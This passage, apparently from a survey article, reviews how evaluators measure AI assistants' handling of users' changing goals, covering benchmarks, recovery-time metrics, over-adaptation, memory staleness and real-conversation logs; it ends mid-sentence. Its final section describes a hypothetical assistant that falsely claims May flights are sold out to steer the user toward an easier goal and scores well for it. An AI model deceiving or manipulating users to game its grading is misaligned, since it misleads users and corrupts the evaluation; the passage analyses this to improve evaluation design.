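A check on the final answer can also miss leftovers from the old goal. An assistant asked to rewrite a hotel enquiry for June could put in the right dates but add that the family is no longer coming in May. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) looks for replies like this that adopt the new request but still describe the abandoned one. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) runs programs written by assistants and checks each requirement separately after every turn to see whether the programs still do something the user has withdrawn. Checks like these keep the exact scoring and catch errors that a single test at the end would miss.

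The simulated users also announce their changes openly. Tack and colleagues' program starts a revision with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that," and each message is meant to make only one kind of change. Clear wording can make a test easier. In UserSWE, three of four agents did better when the developer always described the bug clearly and guessed its cause correctly, although the fourth did worse. Some of the scripted wording in Intent-Eval could make the test harder. In the onion problem, the user proposes the change by writing "the chef bought 2 bags of onions. Does this alternative make sense?" The first sentence sounds more like a fact than a suggestion, and may confuse a model in a way that an ordinary change of mind would not.

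Because the researchers fix the last goal in advance, these experiments can't show whether the assistant helped the user choose a good one. With backward construction, the conversation always ends at a published benchmark problem, so a model that has memorised the answer could get it right without following the conversation. This is less of a risk with the revised problems in Intent-Eval, because their answers differ from the published ones.

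## Tests of how quickly an assistant adapts

Evaluators can measure recovery time, or how long an assistant takes to adapt after the user's goal changes, but they first have to mark when the change happened. This measure distinguishes an assistant that switches to the new goal immediately from one that needs three reminders, a difference that a check on the final answer would miss.

### Counting turns after a shift

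*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how quickly customer-service agents adapt, using the software behind tau2-bench. It has 315 tasks, with 50 in banking, 100 involving an airline and 165 in retail. In each task, the simulated customer has one of five personas, such as an impatient businessperson or a suspicious customer who demands proof, and an ordered list of goals that the agent never sees. For example, one banking customer has to confirm their identity, then asks about recent transactions, then disputes one of them. The customer moves to the next goal after four messages on the current one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks if there is anything else.

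A language model then reads the transcript, finds the shifts and records three counts for each. If the customer introduces a new goal at turn $\tau$, the counts are

$$\text{ack} = t_{\text{ack}} - \tau, \qquad \text{tool} = t_{\text{tool}} - \tau, \qquad \text{outcome} = t_{\text{outcome}} - \tau$$

Here $t_{\text{ack}}$ is the turn when the agent first acknowledges the new goal, $t_{\text{tool}}$ is when it first uses a relevant tool, and $t_{\text{outcome}}$ is when it achieves the goal. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the counts are 2, 3 and 5. An event that never happens has an infinite count.

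In the traveller's conversation, assistant A follows every change and assistant B keeps answering the first request. Suppose assistant E answers the move to June with "June, of course" but lists May fares again. In the next turn it searches for June flights but forgets the toddler. When the traveller then asks for lodging, E handles the request well. In the table, the first reply after each shift counts as 1.

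| Assistant | Shift | Acknowledged | First relevant search | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Lodging | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | June | Never | Never | Never |
| B | Lodging | Never | Never | Never |
| E | June | 1 | 2 | Never |
| E | Lodging | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The separate counts show that E acknowledged the new month immediately but acted on it late and never found a suitable flight. An average could hide this, because if the evaluator leaves out the shifts that E never completed, E's average completion time is 1, the same as A's. Reporting the share of shifts that an assistant completes within a fixed number of turns is safer.

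### What counts as recovery

Rana and colleagues count a shift as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. By this rule, E recovers from both shifts. These are their results on newly written tasks for two models that are now well out of date:

| Tasks | Model | Shifts found | Recovered | Handed over | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 90 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 59.5% |
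| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 101 | 79.2% | 19.8% | 69.9% |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 50 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 134 | 91.8% | 6.7% | 61.6% |

The task success score gives partial credit, with 45% for correct actions, 30% for proper conduct and 25% for passing on required information. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from more goal shifts than Claude but did worse at the tasks themselves.

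Adding the recovered and handed-over columns together makes this less surprising. For the three main models, the total is between 96% and 100% in every set of tasks where the paper's detailed results give both. The agents almost always acknowledged the new goal, so the recovery rate mostly shows how rarely they called in a human. Rana and colleagues conclude that Claude recovers fastest, but the rates in their tables don't measure speed. They also give Gemini 2.5 Flash a recovery rate of 48.6% on the new airline tasks, although they explain in the appendix that they lacked the credits to assess recovery there.

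Calling in a human is sometimes the right decision. In one transcript, a customer asks GPT-4o about limits on wire transfers. The model acknowledges the question, looks up the account, finds nothing about limits and hands the customer over to a human. Under the rule, this counts as a failure to recover, even though the model had no tool that could answer the question.

The same transcript raises doubts about whether the shifts are real changes of goal. The customer's listed goals were to unlock a card and then dispute a charge, but the customer asked for both in the first message, so moving from one to the other isn't a change of mind. The question about wire transfers was new, but it wasn't on the list. The number of shifts also depends on the agent. In retail, the judge found 50 with GPT-4o and 134 with Claude, so the two recovery rates are measured on different sets of shifts.

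### Agents interrupted partway through a task

For an agent that works on its own for several minutes, the evaluator can count actions instead of turns. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that were clicking and typing on copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They took 165 tasks with known answers and had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each one as an incomplete or mistaken request plus an update. The update added, revised or retracted a requirement, and always restored the original task.

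The researchers first ran the agent on the rewritten request alone. They then replayed that run, inserted the update 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. If $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent takes after the update before it succeeds at task $i$, the success rate within $k$ actions is

$$\text{SR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tau_i \le k]$$

Tasks the agent never completes stay in the total $N$ but never count as successes. With added requirements, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty, so the extra actions helped little. The next table compares its final results with those of runs that never received the update.

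| Update | Success without update | Success with update | Difference in average actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | −1.0 |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | −4.4 |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | −8.1 |

Opus was the strongest of six models. Mistral Large 3 was the weakest, succeeding at about a fifth of the tasks with each kind of update.

The shorter runs don't prove that Opus adapted efficiently, because the agent in the comparison was pursuing a mistaken or overly strict request and may have kept searching for something that didn't exist. A better comparison would give the agent the full request from the start. The study doesn't include that comparison, so it can't show how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the websites.

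The clearest waste was in the text the models generated. When requirements were added, Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost exactly the same number of actions but wrote about 1,700 more tokens (words or parts of words) per task. Most of the extra text came in tasks it failed both with and without the additions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed four tasks without an added requirement but failed them with one, and it took about 22 more actions on average in the failed versions.

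An agent can acknowledge a change but fail to act on it. In one example, a user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent may acknowledge the new starting point but leave the old one in the map's "From" box, so its answer is still for the wrong trip.

Zou and colleagues also varied when the update came. Opus did better with an update 80% of the way through (57%) than with one 20% of the way through (47%). They report that smaller models did worse with late updates, but their table has identical figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four positions. This is probably a copying error, so the result for smaller models needs checking.

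### Corrections written by people

Language models wrote the users' messages in both of these tests. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 109 conversations written by people, each of whom played both the user and the agent. Seven conversations involve a corrected goal and six a switch to another goal. In one, a user who works as a personal assistant asks for a flight to Naples for their boss. After the agent finds flights to Italy, the user writes, "Oh sorry. It should be to Naples, Florida not Italy." The boss presumably wanted Florida all along, so this is a disclosure rather than a goal shift, but the agent still has to abandon its search.

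Alkhouli and colleagues score each tool call separately, always giving the model the correct conversation up to that point. The best model, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored about 41% over all the conversations. This design can show whether a model makes the right call immediately after a correction, but it can't measure recovery time. The evaluator replaces any mistake, such as searching for flights to Italy again, with the correct call before the next turn. The thirteen conversations with changed goals are also too few to compare models reliably, though they are a useful source of natural wording.

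### Slower assistants that do better

A newer test, in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), makes shifts harder to notice. The simulated user doesn't fully state the new goal, so the agent has to discover it by asking questions or having a proposed solution rejected. Both use up the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more than a question. A shift can occur when patience runs low or when the agent's question prompts the user to reconsider. Both triggers draw on the same limited number of shifts, so asking more questions doesn't in itself lead to more shifts.

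The researchers report three measures. Reaction is the average number of turns an agent takes to adapt, counting only conversations in which it succeeds. Post-shift success is the success rate after the user's goal changes. Staleness tracks failures in which the agent was still following an old goal, so lower is better. The table shows three ways of running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on an online shopping task.

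| Method | Reaction | Post-shift success | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks questions | 4.2 turns | 45.9% | 9.7 |
| Tracks beliefs about the user in a graph | 4.8 turns | 40.8% | 4.4 |
| Learns a playbook from earlier tasks | 10.1 turns | 53.3% | 8.1 |

The method that never asks questions reacts fastest, while the most successful one takes more than twice as long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more successful methods spend extra turns finding out what the user now wants. The averages may also exaggerate the difference in speed, because an agent that succeeds only after easy shifts will look quick. The belief-graph method rarely stuck to an old goal but had the lowest success rate after a shift, so low staleness doesn't guarantee success either.

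Questions helped much more on tau2-bench's retail tasks, where the success rate after the shift was 33% for the method that never asks and up to 62% for the others. A developer who tuned an assistant only for recovery time might therefore train it to stop asking useful questions.

### Preferences that change between sessions

Suppose the traveller told an assistant last year that they like hostels, then said this spring that they prefer apartments because of the toddler. When they plan another trip in the autumn, the assistant should suggest apartments without a reminder. Evaluators can test this by giving an assistant past conversations that contain both statements, then asking it for a recommendation.

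Two well-known memory benchmarks cover parts of this problem. According to *PairPref* (2026), LongMemEval tests memory of long conversation histories, including preferences and questions that the history can't answer, while PersonaMem tracks users whose profiles change over time. An overall score on a broad memory test is a poor guide to how an assistant handles changed preferences because, as *StaleBench* (2026) points out, such tests mix outdated answers with many other kinds of memory failure.

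*StaleBench* isolates one reason assistants rely on outdated information. Many save notes and later retrieve those most similar to the user's question. A note about liking hostels and a newer one about preferring apartments are both relevant to "where should I stay?", so ranking by similarity doesn't favor the newer note. In a test using facts that had changed over time, this kind of search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. The facts came from a public database rather than from users, but the same problem applies to preferences.

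An outdated memory can be worse than none. In *TEPA* (2026), the user's new feedback completely reverses their saved preferences. An assistant that kept adding notes without removing old ones succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for an assistant with no memory, which could rely only on the new feedback. Condensing the history doesn't necessarily help. Within single conversations, *When Users Change Their Minds* reports that a model scored 0.354 and 0.392 with two programs that condensed the history, compared with 0.367 with the full history.

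Evaluators should also distinguish an assistant that uses the old preference from one that uses neither. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) has separate scores for following the new preference and for letting the old one influence the answer. The traveller's assistant could reply in any of these ways:

| Recommendation in the autumn | Follows new preference | Influenced by old preference |
|---|---|---|
| Apartments | Yes | No |
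| Hostels | No | Yes |
| A general list of places to stay | No | No |
| Apartments and hostels, presented as equally suitable | Partly | Yes |

*MemSyco-Bench* allows an assistant to mention the old preference briefly if it explains that the new one should guide the answer. Under a single accuracy score, the hostels and the general list would be equally wrong, although the assistant may have failed to update the preference when it suggested hostels and forgotten it when it gave the general list.

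### Gradual changes and session measures

Session DCG also rewards timely help by giving each later turn less weight. Scored against the user's current goal, E's replies earn 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3. E loses a point at turn 3 for getting the month wrong and another at turn 4 for forgetting the toddler. Its session DCG is 10.56, or 88% of A's 12.04. The session score therefore reflects the failure that the recovery rate did not capture, but an evaluator can't tell from it that the trouble began when the traveller moved the trip to June.

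The two approaches also treat late shifts differently. Each extra turn the assistant takes to adapt adds 1 to the recovery time no matter when the shift happens, whereas session DCG penalises the same delay less if the shift comes later in the conversation.

Recovery time also needs a clear starting point, which is hard to identify when a goal changes gradually. Suppose the traveller asks about beaches near Lisbon at turn 6, asks about hiring a car at turn 7, and says at turn 8 that a week by the sea sounds better than the city. The assistant then suggests a hotel on the coast. Its recovery time is 1 if the goal changed at turn 8 and 3 if it changed at turn 6. With a session measure, an evaluator doesn't have to choose the turn when the goal changed. They can give partial credit to a reply about city hotels at turn 7, when the traveller may have wanted either the city or the coast.

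Gradual change is also hard for assistants. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginner who wants a stock tracker in Excel and keeps adding features, such as barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a timetable to build it all in a couple of months. Each addition is reasonable on its own, but together they make a large commercial software project. The assistant should say that the timetable is unrealistic.

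Nine models passed an average of only 25% of such scenarios, but each passed 87% to 96% when it only had to keep track of details the user had stated. The models were more likely to spot the mismatch when they received all the requirements in one message. Human reviewers found 87 of a sample of 100 scenarios acceptable on every criterion, so some scenarios may be flawed, but too few to explain the gap.

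### Over-adaptation

An assistant can also switch goals when the user hasn't. The traveller might mention that a colleague loved Porto, and the assistant might start looking for flights there. Recovery time can't detect this mistake, because there is no shift to recover from. It even favours an assistant that adopts every city and date the user mentions, since that assistant will usually have the shortest possible recovery time.

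As with revisions and rejected proposals, an evaluator should therefore report results for real shifts and for passing remarks together:

$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{\text{shifts acted on within } k \text{ turns}}{\text{all shifts}}, \qquad \text{false-switch rate} = \frac{\text{remarks wrongly treated as shifts}}{\text{all such remarks}}$$

Suppose a hasty assistant follows all 50 shifts in a test immediately but also changes the goal after 20 of 50 passing remarks. A careful assistant checks with the user first, so it follows 48 of the shifts, usually a turn later, and wrongly changes the goal after only one remark. The hasty assistant ranks first on recovery time. But if passing remarks are nine times as common as shifts in real use, it will make about 36 mistakes for every 100 such messages, and the careful one about two.

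The rejected proposals in Intent-Eval can supply some of the remarks, but evaluators would have to grade the assistant's reply to each one as well as its final answer. They would also need less obvious cases, because a user who writes "No, keep Lisbon" has clearly kept the original goal. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes wrong answers that rely on an old preference and others that assume a change that never happened. It also counts it as an error when the assistant asks about something the user has already answered.

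An assistant can also be too quick to go along with a real request. *TurnFlow* has a category called "goal shift" in which the user moves on to practical details before settling an important decision, and the assistant should return to that decision when the plan no longer makes sense. On average, the models passed 25% of these scenarios. An assistant that always answered the latest request immediately would have an excellent recovery time but fail most of these scenarios.

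An assistant with memory can carry over-adaptation into later sessions. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user skips an expensive trip to Las Vegas. The user later plans a child's birthday party and says that money is no concern, but the assistant cites the skipped trip and keeps the party cheap. The assistant treats one decision as a lasting wish to save money and lets it override what the user just said.

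*OP-Bench* (2026) reports that assistants with memory scored 26% to 61% lower than the same models without it on a test of excessive personalisation. Assistants without memory have an advantage on this test because they can't bring up a preference they never saved. They would do badly on questions that depend on what the user said last month, so the result is a reason to test both whether assistants remember what users said and whether they leave it out when it isn't relevant, rather than to remove memory. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the latest version of PersonaMem, adds tasks in which the assistant should leave a known preference out of its answer.

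Whether a remark signals a lasting change may become clear only much later. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) tests temporary facts after they should have expired, revised facts after the revision, and stable facts after a long gap. The traveller's remark "no long walks this week, I've hurt my ankle" should affect this week's plans but not next year's, while the preference for apartments should last until the traveller changes it. An assistant that always trusts the latest statement would handle the apartment preference correctly but might still leave long walks out of its plans a year later.

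## What real conversations reveal

An assistant that changes goals too readily does more harm if passing remarks are common and real goal changes are rare. In tests, designers choose those proportions. To measure them in real use, researchers need records of people using assistants for their own purposes. Several large collections exist, but their labels don't match the categories of disclosure, revision and task switch, so the available figures are rough.

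### How often goals shift

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with an assistant about two tasks they chose themselves, for up to ten minutes each. The researchers labelled how each user message related to earlier ones. The shares in the table are recalculated without opening requests.

| What the follow-up message does | Share |
|---|---|
| Extends, deepens or builds on the task | 76% |
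| Makes a completely new request | 17% |
| Tries the same task again or revises it | 4% |
| Asks for a variation on the task | 3% |

About one follow-up message in six was a completely new request, the category closest to a task switch. Revisions are harder to count. The last two rows probably contain some, but a revision such as "make it June instead" could also count as building on the task, as could disclosures and newly formed requirements.

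Even so, these users seem to have changed direction much less often than the simulated users in the main experiment by Tack and colleagues, where a third of the follow-up moves were revisions and another third were task switches. That experiment is a reasonable stress test, but its average scores don't estimate how often an assistant fails in ordinary use.

Programmers' goals may change sooner. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compares programmers' stated intentions with the prompts they wrote to three versions of an assistant. In 27% to 38% of conversations, depending on the version, more than half of the prompts departed from the stated intention. The first departure usually came in the second prompt. But an intention here is a type of activity, such as debugging, so someone who asks for code and then asks what a line of it means has changed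 activity, though they may still want the same program.

SWE-chat (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of people working with coding agents, built from nearly 18,000 sessions on public software projects. A language model gave the user in each session one of four labels. It labeled users "mind changers", meaning they redirected the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code that the programmer kept, and in 8.0% of the rest. For example, one programmer first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it.

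These percentages are less certain than they look, because the model chose the right label in only 69 of 100 sessions that people had also labelled. If $\pi$ is the true share of mind changers, $s$ is the share of them that the model recognises, and $f$ is the share of other sessions that it wrongly calls mind changers, then

$$\text{observed share} = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

If the model recognises 70% of mind changers and mislabels 4% of other sessions as mind changers, the true shares would be 0.9% and 6.1%. If it mislabels only 1%, they would be 5.2% and 10.1%. The label also describes the user's dominant behaviour, so a programmer who revises one requirement in a long, otherwise steady session may not count as a mind changer.

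### Signals that search engines use

Search engine companies can't ask every visitor whether the results were good, so they learned to infer this from users' behaviour. Three of the signals they use have counterparts in conversations.

The first is a reformulated query. When someone searches for "Lisbon hotels" and a few seconds later for "Lisbon hotels with cot", the first results probably didn't help. The equivalent in a conversation is when the user rephrases a request or adds to it.

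The second is dwell time, or how long a searcher stays on a page after clicking. A common rule treats a stay of at least 30 seconds as a sign of satisfaction and a quick return to the results as a sign of failure. The nearest equivalent in a conversation is the time between a reply and the user's next message. This is a poor substitute because it includes time spent reading a long answer, typing the next message and doing anything else.

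What the user does with the reply is usually more informative than how long they take. In SWE-chat, 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the version the programmer saved. But discarded code doesn't always mean the agent did badly. If a programmer asks for a feature, sees it working and decides against it, the agent may have done what the programmer wanted at the time.

The third signal is leaving without a click. This used to look like failure, until search engines began to show weather forecasts, opening hours and short answers on the results page. Search researchers call it good abandonment when a searcher finds what they need there and leaves. An assistant nearly always gives its answer in the conversation itself, so a conversation that ends with no further message from the user may have gone well or badly.

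*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Among conversations with more than one turn, that share was 50%. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation.

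The study gives good reason not to rely on complaints, but its exact percentages depend on Opus's labels. For whether a conversation failed and whether the failure was visible, 94% of those labels matched those of a second model, GPT-5.4. However, both models worked from the same short list of signals instead of the full transcript, which makes agreement more likely, and there are no human labels to check them against. Some of the "walkaways" may have been people who left because they had their answer.

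### One message, three explanations

Messages from users who stay are also ambiguous. Suppose an assistant lists cheap flights to Lisbon and the traveller replies, "I need a direct flight." The traveller may be correcting a bad answer by repeating a requirement the assistant overlooked. They may be disclosing a requirement they had all along but hadn't mentioned. Or they may have decided to fly direct only after the list usefully showed that direct flights cost just €20 more.

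A user who states a requirement partway through a conversation may be repeating it, disclosing one they had from the start, or expressing a new preference prompted by the assistant's response. An evaluator who counts all three as complaints will penalise an assistant for giving people ideas. The transcript shows whether the user is repeating a requirement, but it usually doesn't show whether a newly stated one was there from the start.

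Existing labels tend to combine these cases. Baumann and colleagues report that users pushed back in about 46% of their messages to Claude Code, the most common agent in the data. Their main category of pushback, "correction", covers missing context, misunderstandings, factual errors and changed requirements, so it includes disclosures, repairs and revisions. Their instructions to the labelling model also give "change the button color to blue" as an example of routine progress, although that could easily be a revision. Pushback reasonably measures how much programmers steer the agent, but not how often the agent was at fault.

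Agents had just presented a plan in 14.7% of the cases where programmers interrupted them, although presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of their actions overall. Some of the programmers who interrupted at this point had presumably spotted a misunderstanding, and others may have realised on reading the plan that they wanted something else.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran into the same problem when they collected complaints to improve assistants' answers. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Their labelling scheme counted this as a correction, although the first recipe may have been a good answer to the original request. When they had a model pick out the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, it selected only 47.9%.

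Notes collected by Jin and colleagues show that users can be dissatisfied with a reply even when their next message looks like progress. Participants wrote down why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies, and the assistant couldn't see these notes. One inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. The traveller then asked for a structured breakdown, which reads like a request to build on the answer, but wrote in the notes that the checklist was generic and overlooked the conference they were travelling to. Across the dataset, participants mostly went on to extend the task whatever they had thought of the last reply.

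### How accurately models classify follow-up messages

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so researchers ask language models to interpret users' messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how well this works on WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare models. They labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations, counting rephrased requests, complaints with or without a correction, and requests for missing information as negative feedback. They then had GPT-4o-mini do the same labelling. Agreement between people is measured with $\kappa$, which corrects for chance.

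| Labels | Agreement between people | GPT-4o-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or no feedback | 0.70 | 41.6% |
| Positive, negative or none | 0.74 | 55.4% |
| All six categories | 0.60 | 49.0% |

GPT-4o-mini missed almost two thirds of the feedback. By the study's counts, about 83% of the follow-up messages contained feedback, so labelling every one as feedback would have been twice as accurate as the model on whether a message contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini is now old and small, and newer models do better on related tasks. The model that labelled pushback in SWE-chat was right 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback, but only 67% of the time on which kind it was. On the same two questions, two people agreed with each other 94% and 89% of the time.

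Other researchers skip the categories and estimate satisfaction directly. In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed SPUR, in which a language model lists what seems to have pleased or annoyed users in conversations that people have already rated. The model then condenses these reasons into a rubric and uses it to score new conversations. The rubric makes the scores easy to inspect, but later studies have found that the method works poorly on single turns.

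*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* compared several methods with ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies while planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 |
| Model with no examples | 0.19 |
| Best general-purpose rubric | 0.21 |
| Score taken from the user's most similar past turn | 0.33 |
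| Model with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 |

The SPUR-style method gave only yes-or-no answers, which lowers its correlation with a five-point scale. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) also reports weak results for SPUR on single messages and suggests that a method for judging whole sessions may not suit single messages. Copying a user's earlier rating did almost as well as the best method, so much of what these methods can predict seems to be how generously a person rates, rather than whether the reply met their needs.

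Model-generated reasons can also confuse a newly stated requirement with dissatisfaction. In one example from *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, a user writes, "No, It needs to be near Seattle, WA." One reason the method generates for its prediction is that the user declined with "No". If the user had not mentioned Seattle earlier, the assistant could hardly have given a better answer.

Even when the assistant has seen the user's complaint, an evaluator must still decide whether to show it to the judge. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer, to compare assistants' replies before and after negative feedback. The reward model picked the later reply 58% of the time when it saw the feedback, but 25% of the time when it saw only the original request. Showing the judge only the original request applies the first-request standard,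 which here favoured the reply the user had just objected to.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that judges also have trouble recognizing when a revision has fixed a problem. They looked at cases in which a revision written with the user's feedback had fixed the problem and one written without it had not. A judge that didn't see the feedback preferred the successful revision only 34% of the time for one model and 54% for another. This may be partly because the judge couldn't have known about some of the requirements. But when the researchers planted clear errors in good answers, which the judge could spot without knowing anything about the user, it chose the corrected answer only 55% and 81% of the time. The planted errors are the better evidence, because people often disagreed with the labels for which real complaints a revision had resolved ($\kappa$ of 0.24).

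### What the logs leave out

Better classifiers would still miss goals that users never voice. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in people's private notes but only 450 in their messages. Three leading models' guesses at the users' reactions, based on the conversation, averaged 2.5 out of 5 for similarity to the notes. The notes are imperfect too, since writing them may have made people more critical, and people can't report reasons they aren't aware of.

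Users also act on goals without mentioning them. According to *SWE-Touch*, 59% of SWE-chat sessions include changes that users made to the project themselves. For example, a programmer who dislikes a name the agent chose in the code may change it by hand. The chat doesn't show this edit, so an agent that later restores the old name looks consistent in the transcript even though it has undone the user's work.

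Logs can also leave out whole groups of unhappy users. SWE-chat includes a session only if the programmer saved some work from it, so people who gave up and discarded everything are missing. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions were unrecorded failures with a score of zero, the average would fall to 51.2. Users who leave partway through can also distort trends within conversations. In the notes that Jin and colleagues collected, approval rose from 67% of reactions early in conversations to 79% late in them. The replies may have improved, or dissatisfied users may have left sooner.

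Most logs also end with the chat. They can't show whether the traveller booked the flight or how the trip turned out.

### Letting users see the goals an assistant has inferred

A user can correct an assistant's mistaken guess about their goal if the assistant displays it. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that displays these guesses. After each message, GPT-4o extracts the user's goals, compares them with earlier ones, and combines two goals, replaces an old one or keeps both. It then marks whether the assistant's reply satisfies, contradicts or ignores each goal, and the user can open an explanation with the relevant passages highlighted.

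Twenty people used the system to write an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as conversational language for one and formal language for the other. Ten had the full interface. The other ten had an ordinary chat window that listed the goals but didn't show whether the replies had met them.

People with the full interface reported less mental demand (2.7 on average, compared with 3.9) and less effort reviewing the conversation (2.0 compared with 3.2). They were also more willing to try new ways of wording their requests, while people with the ordinary window often repeated the same prompt. Articles written with the full interface weren't measurably better. By the system's own assessment, replies satisfied an average of 3.7 of the six goals with tracking and 3.8 without. The paper's summary also reports that people saved time, but the evidence for this was weak and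 applied only to reading, and people spent longer checking their goals.

Participants who used the full interface rated the system's accuracy at 4.1 out of 5 for identifying goals, 4.0 for merging them and 2.9 for judging whether replies had met them. Coscia and colleagues didn't compare the system's output with expert labels, so these ratings show only how accurate it seemed to participants. Judging whether replies met the goals was the lowest-rated step, and it is also the one an evaluator would most want to automate. One participant noticed that the system counted a passage as satisfying a goal in one place but treated similar evidence as ignoring the goal in another.

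The study couldn't test how well the system keeps up when a user changes their mind, because the researchers fixed all six goals before the writing began. A traveller moving a trip from May to June would be a harder test of the merging step, which would have to replace the month and keep the detail about the toddler. If the merging step worked, the interface would also produce a list of goals that the user had a chance to correct at every turn, which logs don't provide. The display might influence those goals, though. One participant decided that a reply had met a goal after all once the system pointed to supporting passages.

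### Randomized comparisons and later questions

A company that runs an assistant can test whether a change helped by randomly assigning users to the old or new version. Comparing usage before and after the change is less reliable, because people's use of assistants also changes for other reasons. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the number of user messages per conversation rose about 1.5 times in Microsoft's Bing Copilot during the study period, while it fell slightly in WildChat. A team that had released a new model during that period could have mistakenly attributed the longer conversations to it. Random assignment avoids this problem because the trend affects both groups equally.

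A/B tests don't remove the ambiguity of signals such as message counts. Suppose a company tests a new version of a travel assistant that asks who is travelling before it searches for flights, and its users send 20% more messages. The company knows that the new version caused the extra messages, but not whether users were answering useful questions, exploring better options or repeating themselves.

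Asking users later can help with that. A week after the conversation, the company could ask both groups whether they had booked a trip, whether it suited them and whether they had needed to redo anything. The answers would cover users who left without comment and problems that appeared only after the chat. To reduce the effect of hindsight, the company could also ask a random sample of users before the conversation what they wanted, though this might lead them to state their requirements more clearly than usual.

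Such surveys have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, when about a share $p$ of people report success, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

answers. Distinguishing 44% from 48% takes about 2,500 answers per group. If one user in ten replies, the company has to ask 25,000 people in each. It should also compare the response rates, because a version that annoys people into ignoring the survey could appear to have happier users.

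As with responsive simulated users, comparing only the conversations that contain a goal shift can be unfair, because each version of the assistant may lead different kinds of users to change their goals. Leaving out the other conversations would also lose much of the benefit of random assignment, so the main comparison should include everyone assigned to each version.

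## When the assistant changes what the user wants

An assistant can cause a goal change as well as respond to one. Tests that schedule the changes in advance rule this out, but in ordinary use a reply may persuade the user to want something else. Grading against the user's current goal is then seriously flawed, because an assistant can raise its score by steering the user toward a goal that is easier to satisfy.

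Suppose the traveller wants a cheap flight to Lisbon in May, when every fare is high, and three new assistants each give five replies. F keeps offering expensive May flights, and each reply scores 2 because only the price is wrong. G's first reply scores 0 because it falsely claims that May is sold out. H's first reply scores 2 because it offers the same expensive May flights, but it also says, truthfully, that June flights cost half as much. The travellers using G and H both switch to June, and each then gets four good replies about June flights.

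| Assistant | Goal in force | First request |
|---|---|---|
| F, which keeps to May | 10 | 10 |
| G, which misleads | 12 | 8 |
| H, which informs | 14 | 10 |

Grading against the goal in force ranks H first, as it should, but it also ranks G above F, which rewards G for lying. G could have raised its score in much the same way by bringing up June in every reply until the traveller gave in. Grading against the first request ranks G last but gives H no credit for the information that helped. Grading everything against the final goal doesn't work either, because G's traveller also ends up wanting June.

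### A model of preferences that change

In standard models of an AI system's choices, a person scores the system's actions in one fixed way. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead let the scoring depend on the person's "cognitive state", written $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the world and $\theta$, so a person can score an action highly now but give the same action a low score after their cognitive state changes.

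They say that a system influences someone if $\theta$ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. This covers H as well as G, since both changed what the traveller wanted. The definition doesn't cover whether the influence was legitimate.

If $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$ and $R_\theta$ is the score given by a person in state $\theta$, three ways of adding up the scores over $H$ steps are

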